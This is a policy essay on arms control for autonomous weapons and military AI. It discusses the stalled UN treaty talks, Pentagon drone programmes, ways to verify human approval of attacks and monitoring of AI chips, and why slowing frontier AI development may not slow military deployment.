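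Most of the parties wanted a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian, attributes the failure of an all-night session to Russia. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American opposition as well.

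The compromise asks states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be binding. The Science Diplomat, a news site, reported that experts have two years to draft the text. The United States had wanted a five-year path to a nonbinding one. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) has a more hopeful headline, and governments will now be writing a text rather than only discussing the subject, but any of the 128 states can still block that text in 2028.

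American and Russian opposition to a treaty is slightly at odds with the view that rivalry keeps states from restraint. A treaty would bind both countries, so neither would have to fall behind the other by obeying it. Each may oppose it because it doesn't believe the other would comply, which would fit the rivalry argument well. But they may also want the weapons to use against other opponents. Russia is already using drones that choose their own targets in the war in Ukraine, which would give it a reason to refuse a treaty even if it trusted the United States completely.

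### What the armed forces have done since

The United States wrote the political declaration and promised rigorous testing, but its conduct has fallen short. It made deep cuts to its independent testing office in 2025, and in January 2026 Hegseth treated testing rules as an obstacle. The other endorsers have no formal way to complain about this. The Trump administration made the cuts after the Biden administration had made the promise, which illustrates Jervis's point that leaders can't bind their successors.

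The United States has fielded autonomous systems more slowly than its officials wanted, but not because of any agreement. Under its Replicator programme, the Pentagon planned to field thousands by August 2025. By most reports it fielded only hundreds, because of technical faults and problems with buying and integrating the drones, so the low number is not in itself evidence of restraint.

Spending plans are a more useful early sign, because governments make them before they field anything. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in its budget for fiscal year 2026, the first in which autonomy had its own line. That request came before the 2026 agreements, so it is only a baseline. The first full request after Shenzhen is due in early 2027. There will be no comparable figure for China, which publishes a total for defence without an AI line. China displayed uncrewed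 aircraft, submarines and ground robots at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, but vehicles shown in a parade may be years from service.

The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together. DefenseScoop reported in December 2026 that an internal memo dated 30 November, 11 days after the Shenzhen meeting, set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The plan is compatible with Bessent's description of the understanding, because a human can still launch operations that use autonomous weapons. But it shows that the United States expects to use many more of these weapons.

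Whether the new command improves or weakens control will depend largely on what it has to deliver. A single organisation responsible for drones could set common tests, keep a record of failures and train crews properly, which is hard for scattered programmes. If its commander's success is measured by the number of drones fielded, it will probably prioritise speed, as Hegseth's targets already encourage.

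It is too early to see any effect of the September channel, the Shenzhen understanding or the UN decision on what armed forces deploy. By early December the oldest of them was ten weeks old, and weapons programmes take years. The overdue revision of Directive 3000.09 may be the most informative document in the near term. If the Pentagon keeps or strengthens the review of autonomous weapons, that would at least be consistent with what Bessent described, but dropping the review would make the understanding seem much less meaningful.

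### Checking that a human is involved

To check whether a rival is keeping to the Shenzhen understanding, a state would have to learn how the rival's officers use their weapons, because the weapons look the same whether or not the rival complies. The crew of an American Patriot battery, for example, can approve each interception or let the system fire automatically. They can change this setting in moments, and a satellite photograph of the launcher wouldn't show it. Cheating on the 1922 battleship limits was harder to hide because a battleship took years to build.

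Inspectors could learn more by reading the weapon's software, but they would also learn how to jam or deceive the weapon. This is an unusually severe form of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. The inspected state could also install different software the day after the inspectors left.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way around part of this problem in a 2013 paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. For each attack, a state would keep a sealed record of what the operator saw and did. It would also calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record, and immediately deposit it with an international body. If another state later alleged that a weapon had attacked by itself, the accused state would open the record for that attack and keep the rest secret. Inspectors would recalculate the hash, and a match would show that nobody had edited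 the record since the hash was deposited.

Inspectors could also check the same records at random. Suppose a state has carried out thousands of attacks, 5% of them without human approval. If inspectors opened 50 records at random, they would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one violation. If only 1% of the attacks had no approval, the chance would be about 40%.

These figures assume that the state recorded every attack honestly. A hash can prove that a record hasn't changed, but a state could fake the original record or not make one for attacks it wanted to hide. The record would show how long the operator took, but not whether the operator thought about the decision or just pressed the button. In Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the link before the drone strikes, the state could record only the pilot's last instruction.

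Rules about behaviour that the other side can see would be easier to enforce. The Incidents at Sea Agreement worked partly because crews could see violations, and they could also see violations of a rule that armed drones keep a fixed distance from the other side's ships. Such a rule would cover only a small part of military AI, but it would reduce the chance that two automated systems trigger each other.

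### Counting chips

Most research on verifying AI agreements is about the large data centres where companies train and run advanced models. These are much easier to find than a setting in a weapon, because they need enormous amounts of power and cooling, satellites can see them, and only a few companies make the most advanced chips. In 2024 Akash Wasil and colleagues reviewed ten possible verification methods, including satellite images, customs records, inspections of data centres and features built into the chips.

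Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit suggested in 2023 that chips could occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Inspectors would then check that the snapshots matched the training run the company had declared. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND described six largely independent approaches to verification. Some use the chips themselves, some separate monitoring devices, and some rely on people such as whistleblowers. If one approach failed, the others might still catch a violation.

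None of these systems is in place between the United States and China, and each has weaknesses. Monitoring features in American chips won't cover the chips China makes for itself. Most existing chips lack such features, and a state could hide some of those chips. Better training methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, so a fixed limit on computing power gets looser every year unless somebody lowers it. In a November 2025 draft treaty, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, responded to this problem by proposing to monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, so inspectors would have to look for clusters small enough to fit in a cupboard.

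Even perfect monitoring of data centres would do little to control many weapons already in use. Ukrainian military intelligence reported that Russia's V2U drone, which selects its own targets, runs on an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer made for robots, so a limit on large computing sites would not affect it. Such a limit would matter more for systems that depend on the newest models, such as the planning agents in the Pentagon's January strategy, and most of all for superintelligence.

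### Why slower development may not mean fewer deployments

Dario Amodei's September 2026 call for "pacing the frontier" belongs with these proposals because it concerns how fast companies develop new AI models. He also asked for international tools. Some would be necessary, because without them American companies that slowed down would have no assurance that Chinese companies were doing the same, and the models of pacing suggest that such assurance can determine whether a slowdown holds.

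A slowdown in AI development would not stop armed forces from using the models they already have. Suppose a ministry has found 40 uses for current AI and can field systems for ten of them a year. If every company stopped developing new models for three years, the ministry would still field 30 systems. It might even go faster, because its engineers would no longer have to keep adapting their work to new models. If Paul Scharre is right that the United States and China are competing mainly to adopt AI well, a pause in developing new models would not affect most of that competition. It could also shift effort from building better models to finding military uses for existing ones.

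Pacing could still improve control. Under Hegseth's 30-day target for new models, six important releases a year would mean 180 days of hurried work, while two would mean 60. With fewer releases, testers would also have longer with each model before it was replaced, and so a better chance of finding its rarer faults. But that benefit would depend on the ministry using the time for testing, which neither Amodei's call nor the 2026 agreements require.
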